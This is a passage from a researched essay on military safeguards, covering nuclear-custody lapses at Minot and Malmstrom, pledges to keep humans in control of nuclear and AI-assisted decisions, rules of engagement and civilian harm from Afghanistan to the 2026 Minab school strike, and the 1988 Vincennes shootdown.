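Schlesinger's task force found that the Air Force's commitment to its nuclear mission had fallen sharply since the Cold War. The service had dissolved Strategic Air Command in 1992 and divided the bombers and missiles among commands with other priorities. Fewer senior officers had nuclear experience, and ambitious officers had better prospects in the units that were fighting wars. The task force recommended putting the bombers and missiles under one command, and the Air Force set up Global Strike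 Command in 2009.

The 2007 lapse at Minot is strong evidence against relying on rank and rules alone. The written procedures were still strict, but people had less reason to follow them. The decline took place in peacetime, with no enemy to outpace, so haste can't explain it. Practical drift, the process Snook identified in the friendly-fire shootdown over Iraq, fits better, because years without an accident made skipped checks seem harmless.

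### Malmstrom, 2014

Problems continued under the new command. In January 2014, investigators looking into drug use by Air Force officers found that missile launch officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency exams, some by text message. The Air Force eventually implicated roughly half of the base's launch officers. It removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

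Most of the officers who cheated probably knew enough to pass, since nearly all the launch crews passed when the Air Force retested them. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so anything less than a perfect score could hurt a career. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, said officers had cheated to get perfect marks rather than to pass. Because commanders gave the scores so much weight, the test no longer measured competence, and senior officers who read the scores saw a force with no weaknesses. The Air Force changed the exams to pass or fail.

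A wider review that year found equipment shortages that the high scores had not revealed. Crews at the three missile bases, which looked after about 450 missiles, shared a single set of the tools needed to attach warheads and sent it from base to base by FedEx. This was a practical workaround, but it also allowed the shortage to go unfixed for years.

Neither lapse came close to causing a nuclear explosion, and the warheads' built-in protections held up better than the habits of the people working with them. The lapses matter because nuclear custody has better funding, stricter rules and closer inspection than almost anything else the armed forces do, and its standards still slipped once the work had lost prestige.

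### Promises of human control

The two-person rule and coded locks were designed on the assumption that a person gives the order. As the Pentagon replaces old warning and communications equipment, governments have begun to promise that AI will not change this. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

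The American promise covers the information on which a president acts, whereas the joint statement covers the decision. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Scharre and Michael Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, as Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* reports. The safeguards it names include checking messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires "positive human actions". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the text to the position that Biden and Xi shared. The section's legal force is modest because, according to the title given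 in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, it is a "Sense of Congress", which states a policy without prohibiting anything.

By December 2026 the promises covered military decisions more broadly, but their terms were less certain. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved" in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither account mentions nuclear weapons, and neither side has explained how the agreement will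 work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

The 2022 pledge is a policy, so a later administration can replace it. Mediafax's *SUA dezvoltă o nouă strategie nucleară*, citing NBC News, reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, is writing a new nuclear strategy that gives more weight to short-range weapons in a regional war with Russia or China. The new strategy could keep, reword or omit the pledge.

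A law would be harder to drop. The Senate committee kept the Coons-Reed bill's ban on AI launch decisions in its draft defence act, which is still being negotiated. Liang notes that members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023, and that the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

Even a firm ban on automated launch decisions would not cover the software that shapes what a president sees. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes work on machine learning that distinguishes missiles from false radar tracks, and a Pentagon plan to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find threats that analysts would miss. She thinks such tools could reduce false alarms, including those from faulty sensors, but doubts that software can judge whether a launch makes sense in its political setting. The New Republic's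 *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* raises concerns about using AI even earlier, to predict an enemy launch and help disable the missiles before they fly. A person could approve every step and still act on a wrong prediction. Scharre and Depp say that nuclear uses of AI are, for now, a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

In June 1980 a computer chip failed, and American warning displays showed Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers decided the alarm was false because the numbers on the displays kept changing erratically and the radars and satellites had detected nothing. They could overrule the computer because they could check the sensors directly. A system that merges every sensor into one assessment could remove that check unless its designers keep the separate readings available.

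Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the principle of human launch authority is meaningless without operational safeguards. Engineers turned the requirement that warheads never detonate by accident or without authorization into switches, barriers and limits on probability. Nobody has published an equivalent standard for the warning software, such as a maximum rate of false alarms or a minimum time for an officer to question an assessment.

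## Rules of engagement and civilian-harm limits

The rules for nuclear weapons exist mainly to prevent their use without the president's order. Troops use conventional weapons far more often, so commanders need rules that help them decide, for each strike, whether a target is worth the danger to civilians. Rules of engagement partly serve this purpose. They apply whether a person or a computer program proposed the target, so they are an obvious candidate for a safeguard on AI.

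### How commanders write and change the rules

*Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's legal handbook, describes rules of engagement as commanders' tools for regulating the use of force. American forces work under two sets of them. The standing rules, which in 2020 still dated from June 2005, cover operations in general and deal mostly with self-defence, allowing troops to fire at anyone who attacks them or clearly intends to. For a particular operation, a commander's staff and lawyers draft supplemental measures. These may allow more force, such as attacks on any member of a named enemy force, or restrict it, for example by requiring a general's approval for air strikes on houses.

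A commander who wants a measure beyond his authority asks the headquarters above him, and some requests go to the defense secretary or the president. According to *Purpose And Scope*, part of a Navy manual, the standing rules remain in force until someone rescinds them, but commanders can add supplemental measures. Officers further down may usually tighten the rules for their units but not loosen them. Most soldiers never read the full text, which is often secret, and instead carry a summary card.

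The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Rules of engagement cannot permit what the law forbids, but they are often stricter than the law, so a president or general can loosen them a good deal without breaking it. Most of the changes since 2009 have stayed within those legal limits.

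### Who approves a strike

Suppose an analyst finds an enemy command post in a building next to a block of flats. A planned American strike on it would go through roughly these steps:

1. Intelligence analysts check what the building is, preferably with several sources, and compare it with a list of places that troops must not strike, such as hospitals and schools.
2. A lawyer considers whether the building is a lawful target.
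3. A weapons specialist chooses a bomb and works out which neighbouring buildings the blast would reach.
4. The specialist estimates how many civilians the bomb would kill or injure.
5. An officer with enough authority for that level of risk approves or refuses the strike.
6. The aircrew identify the building again before releasing the bomb, and can call off the attack.

The estimate in step 4 is mostly multiplication. Suppose the blast would reach 600 square metres of flats, with one resident for every 30 square metres at night, and would harm half the people inside. The estimate is 600 ÷ 30 × 0.5, or 10 civilians. If most residents go out to work and the density at midday falls to one person per 100 square metres, the estimate falls to 3.

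For years American commanders compared this figure with a threshold called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If the threshold were 5, a colonel could approve the midday strike but would need a general's approval for the night one. If headquarters raised it to 10, the colonel could approve both. The threshold determines who can approve a strike, but the lawyer and commander must still judge whether the harm would be excessive. The American armed forces reportedly stopped using fixed thresholds in 2018. Armed forces have set very different thresholds, and Israeli officers have described far higher figures in Gaza.

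Requiring senior approval doesn't necessarily prevent a strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike that planners expected to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and he had approved them all.

The estimate also depends on the first step being right. If analysts have wrongly listed the flats as a barracks, everyone inside counts as a soldier, the expected number of civilian deaths is zero, and a junior officer may be able to approve the strike. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes a warning, printed in bold in the Pentagon's manual on choosing targets, that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

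### Afghanistan in 2009

On 4 May 2009, American aircraft bombed the Afghan village of Granai during a battle with the Taliban. The US military's investigation estimated that at least 26 civilians had died. Afghanistan's human rights commission counted 86, and the Afghan government 140. General Stanley McChrystal took command of the American and NATO forces the following month, and on 6 July he issued a directive restricting air strikes on houses. He reasoned that a force could win every battle and still lose the war if it killed the people it wanted on its side. Troops could still call in aircraft to defend themselves when they had no other option.

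The UN mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths every year.

| Year | All civilian deaths | Caused by Afghan government and international forces | Caused by air strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,118 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 2,412 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 2,777 | 440 | 171 |

Civilian deaths from air strikes fell by about two-thirds in two years, although the number of American troops roughly tripled and total civilian deaths rose. An earlier, milder directive from September 2008 may explain part of the fall. Still, this is the best evidence that rules of engagement can change armed forces' conduct within months.

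Officers could also evade the directive. On 4 September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, asked American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz. To obtain the strike, he falsely reported that his troops were in contact with the enemy. Villagers had gathered round the tankers to collect fuel, and Germany later paid compensation for 91 deaths.

Four days after that, Taliban fighters ambushed American advisers and Afghan troops at Ganjgal. *Rules of Engagement* (Amore, 2013), a law journal article, describes how Lieutenant Michael Johnson radioed the enemy's position and asked for artillery, and how officers at the base refused. Johnson and three other Americans died, and a fifth died later of his wounds. Amore argues that the rules and a misapplication of the law of war contributed to the deaths. A military investigation blamed negligent leadership in the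 operations centre. Both explanations could be true, because an officer who fears punishment for a civilian's death may refuse a request that the rules allow. McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, apparently thought this was happening, since in August 2010 he forbade subordinates to add restrictions without his approval.

### Iraq and Syria in 2016–17

When the air war against Islamic State began in 2014, senior officers approved most strikes from a few command centres. The rules loosened in stages. USA Today reported in April 2016 that commanders could now approve strikes expected to kill up to ten civilians in certain areas. In December 2016 Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who led the American-led coalition, let advisers with Iraqi units call in strikes without going through the command centre in Baghdad. Both changes came before Donald Trump took office. In May 2017 his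 defense secretary, James Mattis, said that the rules of engagement had not changed but Trump had given commanders more authority to act on their own.

Civilian deaths then rose sharply. Airwars, a British group that collects local reports of casualties, estimated that coalition strikes killed between 3,923 and 6,102 civilians in 2017, about three times its figure for 2016. The coalition eventually acknowledged a little over 1,400 civilian deaths in the whole war, while Airwars's minimum estimate was about 8,000. In November 2017 The New York Times published a study by Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who had visited the sites of 103 strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five had killed a civilian, while the coalition's reported rate at the time was one in 157.

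Townsend argued that outside counts were inflated and that fighting in crowded cities explained much of the harm. Airwars put more weight on the looser approvals. Both factors probably contributed to the harm, but their effects are nearly impossible to separate because Iraqi troops entered the densest part of Mosul two months after Townsend's order. The counts differ because analysts working from aerial video cannot see people inside a building, and the coalition rarely sent anyone to the site.

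On 17 March 2017, for example, an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a house in Mosul to kill two snipers on its roof. The coalition's investigators concluded that the bomb set off explosives Islamic State had placed there, and that at least 105 civilians died. Some residents denied there were any explosives. On either account, the officers who approved the strike didn't know that families were sheltering inside, so a lower casualty threshold would not have stopped them.

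Units could again avoid the slower approvals by citing self-defence. The New York Times reported in 2021 that a secret American strike cell in Syria had labelled most of its attacks self-defence, including some far from any fighting.

### Kabul in August 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew followed a Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and commanders expected another attack. Analysts watching the video thought men were loading explosives into the car, but the men were probably loading water containers. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. When he drove into his family's courtyard, the crew fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children.

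General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous". The military admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published its own investigation. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then found poor communication and confirmation bias, with analysts reading what they saw as support for what they already believed. He noted that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. He concluded that nobody had broken the law, and the Pentagon punished no one.

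AI is not known to have played any part in this strike. People misidentified the target despite having eight hours of live video and a clear rule against attacking civilians. This weakens the common assumption that having a person in charge is enough of a safeguard. Said recommended placing someone in the strike cell to challenge the prevailing view, a practice known as red teaming.

### The action plan and the cuts

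In August 2022 Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defense secretary, approved a plan to reduce civilian harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that he built on the work of three defense secretaries from the first Trump administration. The plan's 133 actions included hiring specialists at the commands that run operations, opening a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and setting up a single database of incidents.

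The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found real but slow progress. By February 2025, at least six of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete and the rest were partly complete. The Joint Staff had rewritten eight doctrine publications, and the Army had reopened its red-team school. But 14 parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee didn't decide who was responsible for each task until December 2024. An earlier GAO review had found that some officials could not say what counted as improvement, and the Pentagon rejected its advice to set measurable goals, so nobody can say how many lives the plan saved.

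The work then mostly stopped without a formal decision to end it. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for the database and the red-team instructors, and specialists left or moved to other jobs. None of the 11 objectives was complete by the planned date. Two laws still require the Pentagon to have a civilian-harm policy and to run the centre. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with them. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that the centre still had full-time staff and that no compliance plan was necessary.

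Hegseth was also attacking the rules themselves. He dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025. That month CBS News reported that he had eased limits on air strikes and raids outside conventional war zones. *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* quotes him calling restrictions meant to protect civilians "stupid rules of engagement". His supporters can point to Ganjgal, where caution probably led to deaths. That example supports loosening the rules more than it supports cutting the specialists, whose work included finding ways to attack the same target with less risk. Officers on the Joint Staff and in the regional commands told the inspector general that losing the specialists would also lead to wasted munitions and failed strikes.

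### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker, a total of 156. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives an earlier Iranian figure of 168. The Pentagon has published no count.

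The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that by 2018 it had painted walls and a football pitch. Anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times how the strike went ahead anyway:

- One analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, which still listed a military site.
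- Staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, loaded the site into the Maven Smart System with other possible targets. Maven helped them do in minutes work on target lists that had previously taken hours.
- The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and the order shortened the time for checking them.
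- No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. The cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and commanders had also chosen not to involve the team in the planning.

Such a review was customary but not compulsory, and officials don't know whether it would have caught the mistake. It was unlikely to happen with the staff available. One specialist spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would need 25 weeks of 40 hours, and ten specialists would need two and a half weeks.

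The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that there is no evidence that AI chose the school by itself, and the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that people made the final decisions. Global Security Review's *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle* argues that flawed intelligence, not AI, was the likely cause. American forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because their maps and databases placed the embassy at its old address.

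But according to the officials, some of Central Command's staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because automation bias can occur even when a program was not designed to check its data. Most plausibly, old data caused the error, and haste and reliance on AI made it less likely that anyone would notice. This interpretation is based on anonymous accounts of an unpublished report, so it could change.

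After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already found some. This is a real correction, although the Pentagon could have asked for it before the war.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another that day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, were indiscriminate attacks amounting to war crimes. The finding isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

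The Pentagon had not released its findings on the Iran school strike by 27 November. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, sources told The Straits Times that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the midterms (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Both the House and Senate versions of the defence act contain language to force its release.

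### AI in the targeting doctrine

The Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, weeks after the strike, and added a chapter on the future. According to the Bloomberg News report that NDTV carried, the chapter describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It cites the speed of war and adversaries' progress as reasons why full autonomy may become necessary.

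The same document warns users to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply any. It adds new material on reducing civilian harm, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law and the rules of engagement whatever tools they use. It also says AI will help confirm a target's identity by comparing data from several sources. Some targeting experts suggest an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, which might have raised a question about Minab.

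The new chapter sets out what staff officers should prepare for, but it doesn't authorise AI to attack anything, because doctrine guides planning and doesn't give permission to fire. A person who has to start an action can prevent it by doing nothing, but a person monitoring a machine has to notice a problem and intervene in time. The doctrine's warning therefore matters more under the future arrangement, in which people monitor actions that machines start, than under the present one. It is also much less specific than the steps a planned strike goes through today. The Joint Staff said the changes came from a review lasting several years, so they may have little to do with Minab. The public can't check the wording, because the latest edition it can see dates from 2018.

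### How far the rules limit AI

Rules of engagement can limit the use of AI without mentioning it. If a general forbids air strikes on houses, the order covers houses that an AI program recommends as targets. The order also specifies who must obey it, and the force can punish them if they don't, which is not possible under an AI company's usage policy. The fall in air-strike deaths in Afghanistan suggests that units obey when a commander insists.

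However, casualty thresholds apply to one strike at a time. Suppose a force may attack a target if it expects the strike to kill no more than three civilians, and its staff can prepare 20 such targets a day. The rule would allow up to 60 expected deaths a day. If software helps the same staff prepare 200 targets a day, the same rule would allow up to 600. When people did all the work, a shortage of analysts kept the total down. AI can remove that shortage, so commanders would need to limit the total or lower the limit for each strike to keep expected harm from rising.

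The limits are also easy to change. McChrystal tightened them with one directive and Townsend loosened them with another, and neither needed a vote in Congress or months of public consultation. This speed is useful when an AI program fails, since a commander could ban it from proposing targets the same day. But when leaders want quick results, the people under pressure are also the ones who can relax the limits. The pledge to keep people in charge has the same weakness, because it includes little detail on how long a person must look at a target.

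A more specific rule might be harder to satisfy in name only. Commanders could require an analyst to examine recent images of every building before a planned strike and sign a record of their date. For Minab, images from any year since 2018 would have shown the playground. These checks would take time, and a commander under orders to hit 1,000 targets in a day would probably ask for a waiver.

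## The Vincennes shootdown and the Aegis system

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the Airbus, which was climbing out of the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, for an F-14 fighter descending towards their ship. They sent the warnings their rules of engagement called for, and an admiral had agreed that they could fire. Their air-defence system, Aegis, was the most advanced in the Navy, and it measured the airliner's climb correctly until the missiles hit.

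Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony second by second. The tapes record most of the buttons operators pressed, but not what was on the screens of the captain and his two senior officers. Fogarty worked for Central Command, which ran American operations in the Gulf, so his judgments about the command's conduct deserve more suspicion than his timeline.

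### What Aegis did and what the crew did

Aegis links a ship's radar, computers, screens and missiles. It finds and follows many aircraft at once, gives each a track number, and shares the tracks with other ships. It also sends radio queries that a plane's transponder answers with a code. Its radar can't tell an airliner from a fighter.

Crews choose how much of the firing process Aegis automates. In its most automatic mode, they set conditions in advance, such as speed and heading, and the system fires at whatever meets them unless someone stops it. In other modes, a person must act before a missile is launched. On 3 July, people labelled the aircraft, identified it, selected the missile and turned the firing key, whereas some Patriot batteries in 2003 engaged automatically. Aegis had a rule that day for marking high, fast aircraft as assumed enemies, but it applied only from 1,150 knots,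 and the airliner never reached 400.

### Seven minutes

Vincennes was already in a gun battle. Iran and Iraq had been attacking shipping in the Gulf since 1984, and American warships had begun escorting Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. At about 06:15 UTC, mid-morning in the Gulf, the cruiser's helicopter reported fire from Iranian gunboats. Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery headed for the boats at high speed. The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, asked whether the boats were leaving, and Vincennes replied that they were approaching. The two ships opened fire at 06:43, and during the fight Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters.

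Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airfield that airliners and the Iranian air force shared.

| Time (UTC) | Aircraft's distance and height on the tapes | Events on Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy", as orders require for every track from Iran |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable; the track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
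| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports an F-14's code, and an operator writes "F-14" on a large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship proposes to fire at 20 miles; Less agrees but tells it to warn the aircraft first |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
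| 06:54 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet at impact | Rogers turns the key at 06:54:05, and the first missile hits 38 seconds later |

The gun battle with the boats kept distracting the crew. At 06:50 a round jammed in the forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other one. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the command centre. Rogers first heard of a possible air threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the boats.

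Less's consent added little protection because his flagship had no usable live data on the aircraft. He approved the attack relying on Vincennes's report that it was an F-14.

### How an airliner became an F-14

The code that the supervisor reported was probably real but came from another plane. Iranian F-14s sometimes answered queries with a military code, 1100, while Flight 655 sent only a civilian code, 6760. The supervisor read such codes with a separate device, which he aimed at the aircraft when it was over the runway. When he selected the aircraft on his main console, the console's display followed it, but the device stayed pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and Fogarty thought that the device had picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

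A second possible mix-up involved the track number. Vincennes had numbered the airliner 4474, and the nearby frigate Sides had numbered it 4131. The computers correctly merged the two tracks under 4131. Three minutes later the British destroyer Manchester's data link reassigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who then asked for 4474 would have got that plane's course, speed and height. An operator selected 4474 for five seconds at 06:52.

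Later analysts have suggested that a track mix-up explains the reports of a descent. Fogarty ruled this out because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that leaves open whether two had shared 4474. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, and some of the crew remembered the airliner's speed as 445 or 450, when it was about 380. The match could still be chance. Fogarty offered a simpler possibility, that the operator called out the shrinking distance and others heard it as height, or that he confused the two figures on his own screen.

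Nobody settled which explanation was right. The crew's memories don't help much, because several recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet when they fired, while the tapes show it at about 13,000 feet. Fogarty concluded that one of these men was remembering its height as it fell, half a minute after the missiles hit.

### Expectation

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who thought the crew might have fallen into "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. The operator who reported the descent was sure he was watching an F-14. He reminded senior officers of this whenever the internal circuit was free, and witnesses said he was shouting by the end. The captain's air-warfare adviser, who passed the reports on, testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning people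 he had worked with and trusted.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iranian patrol plane to the west seemed positioned to guide an attacker. But airliners used the airfield more often than F-14s did. An F-14 patrol had left about once a day in the previous week, while the timetable for 3 July listed six airline departures.

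Suppose an aircraft taking off was six times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14, and the military code multiplied the odds of an F-14 by 20. The odds would then be 20 to 6, or a 77 per cent chance of an F-14. If an attacking F-14 was only a tenth as likely as an airliner to climb steadily towards the ship, a correct report of the climb would cut the odds to 2 to 6, or 25 per cent. These ratios are invented, and the gun battle made a military flight more likely than usual. A captain might also hesitate to ignore a one-in-four chance of attack. The example shows only how much could depend on the climb, which Aegis recorded correctly.

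The crew accepted one machine reading, the transponder code, without enough checking, then disregarded another, the altitude, because colleagues reported something different. Automation bias therefore explains only part of the case.

### Displays and watch-keeping

Aegis showed the correct altitude, but only on small readouts at individual consoles, and an operator had to remember earlier values to know whether a plane was climbing. The large screens that the captain watched showed only each aircraft's position, course and speed. A large screen also drew the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. Flight 655 was about three miles from the centre of the airway, which Rogers considered unusual for an airliner.

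Bad displays can't fully explain the mistake, because the air-warfare adviser had the aircraft's altitude on a console in front of him. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing. A better screen would have made the mistake easier to catch, but someone would still have had to doubt the spoken reports.

Crist concluded that Rogers's change to the watch arrangement had removed a double check. Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officers into the adviser's post, where they also had to talk to headquarters by radio. That left a less experienced officer coordinating the ship's air defence. As the aircraft approached, this officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and a petty officer asked more than 20 times for permission to assign a guidance radar before the sequence went through.

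One officer challenged the identification by standing up and calling out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The countdown continued, partly because waiting also seemed dangerous. On a carrier's flight deck, by contrast, a junior sailor's doubt stops work until somebody resolves it.

### Rules written after Stark

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. Stark had not fired, and the Navy removed its captain. Under the revised rules of engagement that followed, commanders didn't have to absorb the first shot. The rules still required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before attacking it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent.

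The exception was wide. Supplementary guidance said that the most serious threat was a suicide attacker, who would probably behave normally until the last moment. An airliner could therefore do little to show that it was harmless except turn away or answer the radio. American ships sent nine warnings, but five were on a military frequency, on which the task force's briefing for arriving ships said "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". The other four were on the civilian distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor. The warnings described the aircraft by course, speed and position, and those from Vincennes didn't quote its transponder code, which would have told the pilot that they were for him. Another recommended warning was to point a fire-control radar at the plane, but the airliner had no equipment to detect it.

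Since an airliner and an attacker might both stay silent, silence was weak evidence of hostility, but Rogers counted it among his reasons to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct height or the absence of an F-14 code would have settled the matter, because an attacker could imitate an airliner in both. Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe's view places less blame on the crew and more on the rules, since it implies that the crew could have read every instrument correctly and still have killed 290 people lawfully, as the Navy understood its rules.

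### The captain of USS Sides

The frigate Sides was about 18 miles away, under the same rules and with much the same intelligence. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, did not know what the aircraft was but judged it no threat, only seconds before the launch according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. He told investigators that it would not pass close to his ship, was emitting no radar signals that his crew could detect, and, if it was an F-14, had little ability to attack ships.

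Two sailors on the Sides worked out that the aircraft was an airliner. They said they had told the officer running the watch, but he didn't remember hearing it. Communication therefore failed on the Sides too, but this had no consequences because its captain had already decided against firing.

The comparison suggests that the rules permitted restraint, but it is uneven because the aircraft was flying towards Vincennes, not Sides, and Carlson was not fighting gunboats. In 1989 he wrote in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, that the shootdown was the climax of an aggressiveness he had seen in Rogers weeks earlier. Newsweek's 1992 article "Sea of Lies" argued that Rogers had sought the fight with the boats and that the Navy had concealed his ship's position in Iranian waters.

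The record of the air engagement doesn't show that Rogers was eager to shoot. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away. His decision to pursue the gunboats is easier to criticize. They were a legitimate concern because they had fired near a helicopter, but a cruiser designed to defend fleets against missiles didn't have to chase them. Joining that fight meant he had to manage two battles at once, with very little time to deal with the aircraft.

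### What the Navy concluded and changed

The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's errors. Crowe told reporters that the aircraft was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles an hour and was outside its usual air corridor, but Fogarty's report contradicted all three claims (Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). The official explanation changed because the ship had recorded its own data, which the Navy sent to its laboratory in Virginia within days.

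The corrected facts had little effect on anyone's career. Fogarty found no negligence and said that Rogers had acted prudently given the information he had. Crist issued the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. This is partly fair, since the airport's controllers gave the pilot no warning, but it doesn't explain why the crew reported that a climbing plane was diving.

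The technical and training recommendations were more searching:

- Fogarty wanted altitude on the large screens, and Crowe asked for a sign showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.
- Fogarty wanted the code-reading device to follow the selected aircraft automatically.
- He asked for training in dense civilian air traffic and a study of stress in command centres.
- Crist promised to correct the order that labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy.

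Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which developed team training and experimental displays. The programme was a serious response to the medical team's findings, but it dealt more with how crews process information than with how much doubt should stop them from firing.

### Gettysburg, 2024

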